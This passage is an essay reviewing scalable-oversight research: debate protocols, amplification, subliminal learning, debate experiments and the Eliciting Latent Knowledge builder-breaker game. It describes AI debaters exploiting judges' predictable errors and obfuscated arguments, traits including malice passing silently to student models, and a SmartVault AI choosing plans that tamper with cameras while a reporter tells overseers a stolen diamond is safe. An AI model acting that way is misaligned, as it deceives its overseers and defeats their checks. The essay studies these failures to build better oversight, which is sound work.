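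Another researcher accepted that pure imitation is probably safe but doubted that it could produce capable enough systems. People learn new things over months and years, while a model trained on their behaviour captures only a snapshot of it. The researcher gave the example of a chess program that has taught itself to play at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2,500, and was sure that a second model could not study records of that improvement and then extend it to 3,500 without further training. Developers would have to add some other kind of learning, and the safety argument for imitation would no longer cover the result. For example, if they trained a Pac-Man player to imitate people who were kind to the ghosts, and then let it improve by maximising its score, the kindness would soon disappear. The other participant replied that better imitation could also copy the way people learn, though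 no current system has shown this ability.

### Whether a student can improve on its teacher

If small errors shrink over time, as Christiano expected of corrigible systems, a later model could be better aligned than an earlier one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on a more limited form of this hope. It aims for oversight as good as a human could give with a full understanding of the AI's reasons and unlimited time to reflect. If an AI has to act as the judge, the plan suggests "bootstrapping", in which the previous generation, already aligned, judges the new one.

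A commenter objected that no fully aligned model existed or would exist soon. The commenter argued that bootstrapping would align a model at most as well as its predecessor, and probably less well, because optimising against an imperfect judge exploits the judge's flaws. One of the paper's authors thought that the new model could be either better or worse aligned. A more capable model can be better at finding the inputs on which it would misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on a wider range of situations. The commenter also thought that training on human ratings only hides misalignment, while the author thought that it works for present systems.

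Both could be right about different faults. If a model means well but behaves badly in a few unusual situations, further searching will find more of them, and its successor can improve on it. If the model has a systematic bias, it may not regard the bias as a fault or may have reasons to conceal it, and a more capable model that shares the bias will not look for it.

A bias can also pass to a student through material that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, without that liking, on the numbers alone. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, some of the student's answers became malicious too, although the team had removed numbers with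 sinister associations, such as 666. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different underlying models. The team also proved that, if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

Amplification seems likely to meet that condition, because the natural way to train each new model is to start from the previous one, and copies of that previous model help write the training answers. If H writes every final answer, less can pass from the old model to the new one than in an experiment where a model wrote everything. But if H mostly approves text that the assistants drafted, H could read and endorse every word and still pass on a trait that H doesn't have. Evaluators should therefore test the new model directly for faults found in its predecessor, even when they see nothing wrong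 with the training data. They could also repeat the distillation with a student built on a different underlying model and compare the two students.

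## Checking that a debate is no worse than its judge

The overseer in a debate is the judge, so a debate meets the standard if the judge's verdict afterwards is at least as trustworthy as the one the same judge would have reached without it. Irving and colleagues hoped for much more in 2018. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, debate can lead the judge to correct verdicts on questions that no judge could work out alone.

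### What a weak judge can settle in theory

To find out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then worked out which questions the program could settle as the agents, Alice and Bob, gave it more help.

1. Without help, the program can settle only the questions it can answer for itself.
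2. If Alice may propose a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as in a sudoku.
3. If Bob may attack Alice's proposal, the program can settle whether any proposal survives every attack.
4. Each further reply extends the range. If the number of replies may grow with the length of the question, the program can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

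A short debate can replace a very long calculation, such as counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her claim in two, say 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that the first figure is right, so he disputes the second. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks the part that contains her error. After about seven splits, a single number is left, say 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge has done only a few additions and one check. A count up to a trillion would need only about 40 splits. If Bob is a strong debater, Alice's best strategy is to start with the true count.

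The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes in the additions or the final check. The theorist can also choose a judging program to suit the problem, whereas developers have to take human judges as they are. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and inferred from it that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the agents' own capacity limits debate in practice. They left it to experiments to determine whether people are above that threshold.

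Now suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, a common slip. Alice can safely claim 26 primes, because she can make the debate end on 91. Bob can still prevent the wrong verdict by pointing out that 7 × 13 = 91, and proponents of debate are counting on such replies. But not every mistaken belief has a correction that short, or one that the judge will accept. Irving and colleagues discussed belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They also imagined a judge deciding a dispute about one line of a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The agents could narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check by logic alone, but the judge might not know what most of its words mean. Nobody knew whether people can reliably check such an inference.

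Their suggested remedies included using panels of judges, selecting judges for ability, teaching people to judge better, and finding out which questions people can't judge. Knowing which questions those are would let agents win by admitting ignorance when they can justify it. They considered honest ignorance acceptable but warned that successful lies could be disastrous.

### An opponent who chooses the question

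A judge who is right 98 per cent of the time may not be reliable enough for a debate, as this example with invented numbers shows. An honest agent recommends one of the two transit designs and supports it with 100 claims, all true. The judge holds a settled but mistaken view on 2 per cent of claims of this kind, and these errors are independent across claims. The opponent picks one of the 100 claims, and the judge's ruling on it decides the debate.

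If the opponent picked a claim at random, the honest agent would lose 2 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows the judge's views looks for a claim that the judge gets wrong, and the chance that 100 claims include at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

| Share of claims the judge gets wrong | Honest agent loses if the opponent picks at random | Honest agent loses if the opponent knows the judge's mistakes |
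|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

In the first row, the judge would have done better by tossing a coin between the two designs. The debate fails the overseer standard even though the judge already held each mistaken belief. The beliefs are inherited, but the bad verdict is an introduced failure, because a rare mistake would not have decided it without the opponent's search. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of the same effect in AI-written research, where optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

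The result depends on whether the opponent can predict the judge's mistakes. If they were momentary lapses of attention, nobody could predict which claim would trigger one, and the honest agent would lose only 2 per cent of debates.

Like a vote among copies of an AI, a panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. With a majority vote among three judges whose errors are independent, the honest agent's chance of losing falls from 87 per cent to about 11 per cent, and with five judges to less than 1 per cent. If all the judges have the same misconceptions, the chance stays at 87 per cent however many judges there are. Some biases are common enough to make shared mistakes likely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in this kind of oversight.

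The example also leaves out the honest agent's reply. In a fuller debate, that agent could explain why the disputed claim is true, and would lose only if the judge was still mistaken afterward. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often judges remain mistaken after hearing the best available correction, which is harder to measure than how often they make mistakes in the first place.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

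Debates can fail even when the judge rules correctly on every claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on a project in which people played both the debaters and the judges, often debating physics problems. The team found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop most of them.

For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The team answered this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since moved to, so it can't tailor its answer. Debaters could also gain by being overconfident. If one debater gives a claim a 99.99 per cent chance of being true and the other gives the correct figure of 98 per cent, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the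 outcome will favour the overconfident debater 98 times in 100. The team therefore used a scoring method that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number has factors. The dishonest debater replies that it has no factor below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because finding out would mean making progress on factoring the number. If the dishonest debater splits one of the claims into smaller ranges, the honest debater has the same problem again, and nearly every range the judge could check really does contain no factor.

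The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint, saying that the honest proof must contain a mistake that is hard to locate. The judge then hears two long arguments and two vague objections. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably learn to recognise this particular trick, but they constructed less recognisable versions for all of the physics questions they had been studying. In these versions, the debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then supports the subclaim with others chosen in the same way, and soon has many plausible steps in which nobody can easily locate the false ones.

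If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a debate that examines a single step chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. In the team's honest arguments, judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step to favour the right side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

Obfuscation can therefore work even if the judge makes no mistake about any claim they see. It can still make the judge worse off, because a judge who would have remained unsure about the transit designs might be convinced by an argument that has withstood every objection. Barnes and Christiano concluded that developers could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed that many important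 decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument. The problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem because its agents have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw.

### Writing the whole argument out

The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) address obfuscation by having one agent write out every step that a careful person would need to check the conclusion. The other agent may object to one step, and only that step goes to human judges, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest agent needs little more computing power than it takes to work through the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited power.

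In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and asks for studies with clear methodological flaws to be excluded. When the first agent excludes a study, it has to predict what share of people would call that study flawed, say 75 per cent. If the second agent objects, developers ask human raters whether the study is flawed. The first agent wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 per cent. Otherwise, the second agent wins.

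In this scheme, human answers may vary between people and between occasions, but the pattern of answers defines what is correct. If most raters wrongly regard small studies as flawed, an honest agent has to predict that most will say so, and the final answer will reflect their misconception. The guarantee is therefore a form of the overseer standard. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors left open the problem of what happens when the human answers are wrong on some subset of questions.

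The proof also assumes that small shifts in human opinion don't add up to a different conclusion. Specifically, if no answer's probability moves by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion must move by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgements depends only on K, but it can be large. The published protocol sets d = 150K and requires 192 × d² × log 100 samples of the disputed step, or roughly 20 million for K = 1, to check the agent's prediction to within one part in 600. Even then, the proof guarantees the honest side only a 60 per cent chance of winning, though developers could repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. The proof was meant to show that the number of judgements stays constant as arguments get longer, so a better analysis might reduce that number.

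The other drawback is that a complete, human-checkable argument has to exist and be short enough for an AI to write out. For the transit decision, the agent would need to justify every estimate and trade-off in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-agent protocols that aim to keep the efficiency without the second agent, for computations that rely on outside answers such as human judgements. Removing the opponent leaves one fewer party who might exploit the judge, but the remaining agent can still benefit from answers that people get wrong.

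### An opponent who only has to be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), goes back to exploring only part of a large argument and changes the second agent's role. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. Alice earns a reward for correctly identifying the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger.

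Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose that one of her four subclaims is false and neither agent can tell which. Bob gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true, but remains certain that one is false and that the whole argument fails. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she obscures the next level in the same way, his error there is about 6 points. She therefore earns little by building an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

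In general, the researchers prove that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can produce probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. How much more he needs depends heavily on q, the number of subclaims Alice may offer at once. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 4,000 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The method's weakness is that Bob can also defeat a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the majority survives even if one-sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A mathematical proof that fails if any one of its 100 lines is wrong is much less stable. In the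 transit case, a cost estimate that averages many comparable projects would do well, while a forecast that fails if any of a long series of assumptions is wrong would not. When no stable argument is available, an honest Alice can lose, which makes the method less useful, but it still protects against false answers.

Evidence from many sources can be less reliable than it looks. If five forecasts of passenger numbers all rely on one faulty survey, a debate that treats them as five independent pieces of evidence will give an overconfident answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight protocols, including debate, may not work, partly because there is no good method for combining correlated evidence.

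The theorem guarantees that, under the stated conditions, agents trained to an equilibrium will answer correctly on nearly all questions drawn from the training distribution. It does not guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict in every debate. The first version of the theorem contained an error, which three researchers later found and repaired by redefining stability, and the revised paper of July 2026 includes the correction. Both versions treat the human's answers at the end of the debate as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem of systematic errors in those answers to future work.

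### A judge who is consistently wrong

By 2025 researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were treating human error as a problem in its own right. AISI says such oversight methods aim to reduce harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon." If people are wrong about some of the easier problems, their mistakes carry over into the answer to the harder one.

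*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument relies on an imaginary process, M, that would produce every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge to decide each line of debate. Running M would take too much computation, so debate is supposed to produce the same answers with far less. The developer then has to show both that the trained system gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true.

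Requiring a system to agree with M is the overseer standard with a very demanding overseer, comparable to HCH. The standard does not require M's answers to be true. Proving only this agreement shows that the system is about as good as an exhaustive debate in front of human judges, and such a debate may give poor answers if the judges share a bias.

Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, so their case only has to limit systematic ones. Because AI models would simulate most of the judging, the limit applies both to how far the human judges depart from the truth and to how far the simulated judges depart from the humans. A simulated judge might, for instance, deliberately misrepresent the humans to help the system in training. Developers could test the human judges with trial debates on questions whose answers are known, such as those in mathematics. But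 the results might not carry over to questions without known answers, and it is unclear how low the rate of systematic error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and did not think anyone could make a strong argument of this type with the techniques available at the time.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. The remedy assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

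1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
2. Bob may overrule the judge's answer to any question he chooses and substitute his own.
3. He may do this on no more than a fraction ε of all the questions that might come up.
4. Alice wins only if her argument survives whichever answers Bob overturns.

If the assumption about the judge holds, an honest Bob can use this power to overturn the judge's mistakes. Bob could never list every answer he wants to overturn, so developers would save a copy of him at the start and ask it about each question as it arises. They would also test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't object too often.

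In the example of the 100 claims, this rule would make Alice lose every time if every claim is essential, because Bob needs to overturn only one answer, which uses almost none of his allowance. To win, she would need a case with enough independent support to survive the loss of several parts. Wei Dai raised a more general form of this problem. The questions that bear on any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so if Bob chooses which answers to overturn after seeing the topic, he might be able to overturn every relevant one.

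The value of ε also depends on which questions it is measured over. Suppose people ordinarily face a million questions in some field and are wrong about 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent. Trained debaters could steer every debate to those 20,000, and a judge who is right 98 per cent of the time in ordinary work would then be wrong in every debate. Developers can find out which questions trained agents lead to by watching their behaviour. But *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* acknowledges that a limit on the judge's mistakes on those questions is only an assumption.

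Dai asked how to determine ε by experiment when there are no true answers to compare with. Larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. A less comfortable suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, so that the safety margin depends on how much caution developers can apply while still making useful progress.

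Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether every slightly altered version of the full computation, which is too large to run, is safe. The second is whether training reaches one of those versions. Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question no, however good the training is. Security amplification addresses a different problem, messages that corrupt the overseer, whereas this bias can affect judgments even when nobody has corrupted the judge.

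A debate can also affect the judge in ways that the verdict doesn't show. In the transit case, an agent might win honestly with true claims about cost, but choose claims that also make the judge distrust a particular contractor. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this possibility in a mathematical model based on the 2023 protocol. In the model, a debater can shade its estimates by amounts too small to make it lose the debate, and the information it passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. To apply the overseer standard fully, developers would also have to compare the judge's other beliefs before and after the debate.

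### What the experiments compare

An experiment can compare a judge's verdict after a debate with the same judge's verdict alone, with an expert's verdict, or with the known truth. Most researchers score answers against the truth, but this tests the overseer standard only if they also score the judge's answers without a debate. If a judge scores 90 per cent after a debate but 95 per cent alone, the debate has failed the standard.

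The first debate experiment compared the judge's accuracy with and without debate. Irving and colleagues used as their judge an image-recognition program that sees only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to support their answers. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The conditions were favourable, because an agent could choose which pixel to reveal but couldn't lie about what it showed.

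Debates in words gave less consistent results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested human judges on difficult reading-comprehension questions and found that debate did not help them. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debates between more persuasive language models led judges to more truthful answers. Reviewing the evidence to early 2025, Buhl and colleagues say that debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. They say the improvement had not carried over to experiments with little or no such gap, including those of Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker language models to judge stronger ones.

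This pattern limits what we can conclude from the successes. If the debaters have read a document and the judge hasn't, a judge working alone is a very low baseline, and a few accurate quotations would help even if the arguments around them were worthless. The comparison therefore tests the overseer standard only for an uninformed judge. Someone who proposes to replace a planner who has full access to the files needs to know whether debate is no worse than that planner, so the baseline should be a judge who has read the same material.

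More recent experiments come closer to how developers would use debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's answers more accurately and, as its title indicates, reports a benefit. The judge sees a problem and a proposed answer, and in the debate condition also sees a critic's view or argument. The paper compares debate with the judge working alone, as the overseer standard requires. It also compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser makes a case to the judge. Beating consultancy shows that an opponent is useful, but it can't replace the judge-alone comparison, because consultancy may itself leave a judge worse off than no advice.

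It also summarises a 2025 study of four games in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. For a given gap in strength, measured by a rating like those used for chess players, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the stronger side improved. The study compares methods of oversight only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them is better than the overseer working alone. It does suggest that if debate passes a test with today's agents, the test will need to be repeated with stronger ones.

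*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares debate with the judge alone most directly, because it records what the judges believed before each debate. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries and required specialist knowledge. Human judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debates and 57.61 per cent afterwards, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). On related topics their accuracy rose from 50.56 to 58.43 per cent. The paper treats this as a benefit that transfers, but a p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for that.

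The human sample appears to be small, since the main percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. The result favours debate under the overseer standard, but it also shows that a method can meet this standard and still leave judges often wrong. Judges improved by 16 points and still answered more than two in five questions incorrectly.

AI judges in the same experiments had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). If the drop is real, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 a worse judge than it was alone, which would violate the overseer standard. Both AI judges started with much higher scores than the people did, so they had fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right answers that it could change.

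Average accuracy can rise even when debate makes some judgements worse. If debate changes 25 judgements from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, the net gain is 15, but the ten are failures that debate introduced. Evaluators should count changes in each direction and look for anything the ten have in common, such as a type of claim on which the same misleading argument works repeatedly. They should also run the test with debaters trained against the judges in question. Debaters without that training have had no chance to learn the judges' weaknesses, so their debates can't show what happens when an opponent knows how to exploit them.

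## Deciding which failures count against a scheme

An experiment can measure how many judgements a debate made worse. But most objections to amplification and debate concern systems that nobody has built, so the objector has to describe a failure instead of measuring one. An evaluator then has to decide whether that failure could happen, and whether the overseers would have failed in the same way without the scheme.

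### The builder and the breaker

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes alternating between proposing a way to train AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which it fails. The relevant failure is "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives Christiano and resists his attempts to correct it, so an honest mistake doesn't count. He also rejects a method if it is uncompetitive, meaning that the AI it produces can't keep up with systems trained without the safety measures.

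Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presented the method as a game between a builder and a breaker.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail.
3. The builder describes the system that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
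5. The builder may ask for more detail and argue that the story contradicts itself, or that training would produce the good system after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

Suppose the builder proposes training on human feedback. The AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. The breaker replies that some plans involve gaining influence in ways no viewer can see and using it to feed the cameras false footage. That footage can look better than anything that could really happen, so the AI chooses such a plan.

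The builder then proposes amplification, which gives the viewers AI assistants to point out consequences they missed. In the breaker's next story, the AI has learned from a huge number of videos how the world works, and can predict things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The assistants can't reproduce this knowledge by splitting up the work, because acquiring it took far more computation than an assistant uses to answer a question. If the overseers refuse to use the AI's predictions, their system is uncompetitive. If they use the predictions, they still can't see the off-screen events, and the camera trick works again.

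Some failure stories prove implausible when the builder questions them. Christiano also considered imitative generalisation, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and make predictions with. He imagined it failing because the AI simulates everything atom by atom, but no computer can run a detailed simulation of a room that contains the computer itself. He then assumed only that the AI's model was unlike anything people are used to, and found that the difficulty remained.

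The breaker needs little evidence, because Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. He does this because he wants methods that keep working however capable AI becomes. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. Even such a method wouldn't be proven safe, since he expected to have at best some convincing arguments and a few years of failed attempts to break it.

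The game also addresses the main complaint in Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), that no single version of the scheme seemed to solve all its problems at once. A builder who repairs a strategy must defend the repaired version against every earlier story.

But the game doesn't compare the AI with people, so a builder can't win a round by showing that a human in the AI's place would have done the same. Defenders will make that argument under the overseer standard, so evaluators need a way to check it.

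### A test for inherited failures

Suppose developers want an amplified system to choose a transit design. An objector says a lobby group could send it a clever moral argument that passengers fifty years from now don't matter. The defender replies that the same argument would have convinced the human planners. Even if this is true, the system may not have inherited the failure from them. An evaluator can use five steps to decide whether it did.

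1. Describe the failure as a sequence of events, from what reached the system to who suffered.
2. Put the overseer in the system's seat, with the same inputs, time and powers. If the overseer would have avoided the failure, the scheme introduced it.
3. If the overseer would have failed too, ask whether the scheme made the failure more frequent, larger or faster.
4. Ask whether the overseer could have consulted somebody, waited or stopped, and whether the scheme removed that option.
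5. Call the failure inherited only if the scheme made it no worse and removed no such option. Otherwise, call it introduced.

The system's seat is the job it does. If an AI writes a program and a person reviews it, the AI is in the programmer's seat. If the reviewer misses a hidden feature, that is no evidence that a human programmer would have added it.

The third step is necessary because three things determine how much harm to expect:

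expected harm = how often the situation arises × chance of failing in it × harm done.

The defender's reply about the lobby group concerns only the chance of failing. A scheme can leave that chance unchanged and still increase the other two quantities. Suppose one argument in 10,000 is false but would convince the planner. A planner who reads ten arguments a year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting one. Now suppose a system generates 10,000 arguments and shows the planner the most convincing. The chance that at least one is false but convincing is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the system tends to pick such an argument, the planner becomes up to 630 times as likely to be wrong, though no more gullible.

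By the same reasoning, the scheme introduces the failure in eric_langlois's search example, because H, working alone, would almost never have come across the option that H misjudges.

A system can learn to exploit flaws in its overseer's evaluation even if no part of it is trying to mislead anyone. Wei Dai pointed out that the training process can find these flaws. A model might think about an unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger one, and training then reinforces that way of thinking because it earned a high reward. An overseer who inspects the model for hostile intentions finds none.

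Speed matters mainly because it removes chances to stop. After human planners approve a bad tunnel, they may spend a year on consultation and contracts, and somebody may notice the mistake in that time. A system that approves the same tunnel and places the orders that afternoon leaves no time to catch it. Distillation can remove such chances less visibly, because it trains a model to give in one step an answer that H reached after asking questions and thinking about the replies.

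A defender may instead say that the objection would also apply to computer emulations of people. If so, the fault doesn't come from a badly trained model. But emulated people could run fast, in enormous numbers and from identical starting points, and no present-day planner works like that, so the evaluator still has to compare the emulations with ordinary people in steps 3 and 4.

### Eight cases

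The table applies the test with one careful person, competent at the job in question, as the overseer.

| Failure | Would the overseer fail too? | What the scheme changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Yes, given the same evidence | Nothing, if the system can still ask when the choice matters | Inherited |
| A lobby group sends a false moral argument, and the system accepts it | Probably | Nothing, if the system meets such arguments no more often and has as long to reflect | Inherited |
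| The system picks a false argument because it persuades people | Yes, after hearing it | Searching makes such arguments far more common | Introduced |
| A well-meaning system builds an unaligned successor | Possibly, since human developers run the same risk | It may build the successor before anyone can review the design | Inherited only if the overseers have the same chance to review and stop it |
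| A group runs an optimiser that none of its members understands | No, a person working alone would have no such program to run | Dividing the work hides the program from everyone | Introduced |
| A program solves a puzzle and also sends out radio signals | No, a human programmer would not have added the signals | Training rewards only the behaviour that people test | Introduced |
| A thief tampers with the cameras in a way that would fool anyone | Yes | Nothing, if the system knows only what the footage shows | Inherited |
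| A million copies of one person all hear the same bad argument | Each copy is as likely to accept it as the original | The copies all fail together | Introduced |

Proponents and critics would agree about the apples example. But when a wrong guess would be expensive or irreversible, a careful person would check before acting, so a system that doesn't or can't check has introduced the failure.

Wei Dai would count the lobby group's argument against the scheme, since he denied that an AI is benign if it lets hostile messages mislead its user. He also thinks such failures could be common. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to assume human values are more robust. He worries that AI could put people in new situations faster than their moral judgement can adjust. If he is right, even a well-meaning scheme will make these failures more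 frequent, and few of them will count as inherited.

Manipulation can be hard to count because its victims may never notice it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer choosing a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips and see nothing wrong with this. Before seeing it, the viewer would have been equally willing to watch many other advertisements, almost none of which would have led to paperclips. The outcome therefore looks suspicious even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

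Comparisons of this kind can also mislead. If people slowly went mad in most mixtures of air, averaging over the mixtures would make sanity look like the result of manipulation. Evaluators would need a separate reason to prefer the air people are used to.

People disagree about the well-meant successor because they want a scheme to achieve different things. Christiano's definition of alignment allows this mistake. But for anyone who wants a guarantee against unaligned AI, as he says MIRI does, it still counts as a failure even if human developers might have done the same. Under the test, the verdict depends on how much opportunity the overseers had to review the design. If a system designs in a week what a human team would have designed in two years, the overseers lose most of the time in which they might have found the fault.

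Yudkowsky and Christiano would both count the optimiser that no member of the group understands as a failure of the scheme. A defender who switches the baseline to HCH could still call the failure inherited, arguing that HCH would run the same program. To rule out this argument, the baseline throughout the table is an unaided person.

Both sides would count the radio signals in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example against a scheme, since Christiano wants to prevent such side effects and does not argue for excusing them.

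Using a million copies of one person adds a risk that they all fail together, though the failure can look inherited from that person if one considers only averages. Suppose a bad argument convinces one person in a hundred. If a million different people hear it, about 10,000 accept it and 990,000 can object. If a million copies of one person hear it and all react alike, there is a 99 per cent chance that none accepts it and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average is still 10,000, but there is now a real possibility that nobody is left to object. A proponent could reply that developers can try important messages on a few copies first, or use copies of different people. A proposal that includes such precautions might deserve a different verdict.

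### What the system knows and the overseer can't see

The verdict on the thief assumes that the system has no more information than a person watching the same footage. Christiano and colleagues apply a stricter rule when the system has more information.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted footage people rate best. Suppose a thief will swap the diamond for a fake that no human could detect on camera. A human guard watching the screen would say the diamond was safe, but the AI may be able to predict the footage only because it has worked out that the thief will leave a fake. They want the AI to answer no if asked whether the diamond is still in the room.

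To get that answer, they add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. People can train it only in situations simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Two different reporters could get a perfect score in this training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while the "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage. They agree in every case that people can judge correctly, but the human simulator reports that the stolen diamond is safe because a person watching the footage would believe it was.

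The human simulator meets the overseer standard, because it always gives the answer its overseer would have given. Yet Christiano and colleagues treat it as their main example of failure. Training may even favour it, because if people make a mistake in the training answers, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the direct translator, which doesn't copy it.

Excusing the human simulator would also cause a practical problem. The SmartVault chooses plans by their ratings, and people who rely on a human simulator will give high ratings to plans that fool the camera. A search through enough plans will find some that tamper with the camera, even if there is no thief. The blind spot that the reporter inherited from people then leads to new failures, which the scheme itself introduces. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to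 depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI could find ways around them.

Under the stricter rule, a wrong answer counts against the training strategy only if the breaker shows that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew this. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know", but a strong sign is that some part of the model's calculations tracks the fact in question and the model predicts better because of it. If the thief deceives the predictor too, the wrong answer doesn't count. Under this rule, the person who takes the system's place in the five-step test gets everything the system has worked out, as well as the footage.

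Better overseers can narrow the gap between what people can see and what the model knows. One strategy has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator uses number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, still gets a perfect score. That reporter fails later, when the AI exploits a property of the transistors that no human knows about.

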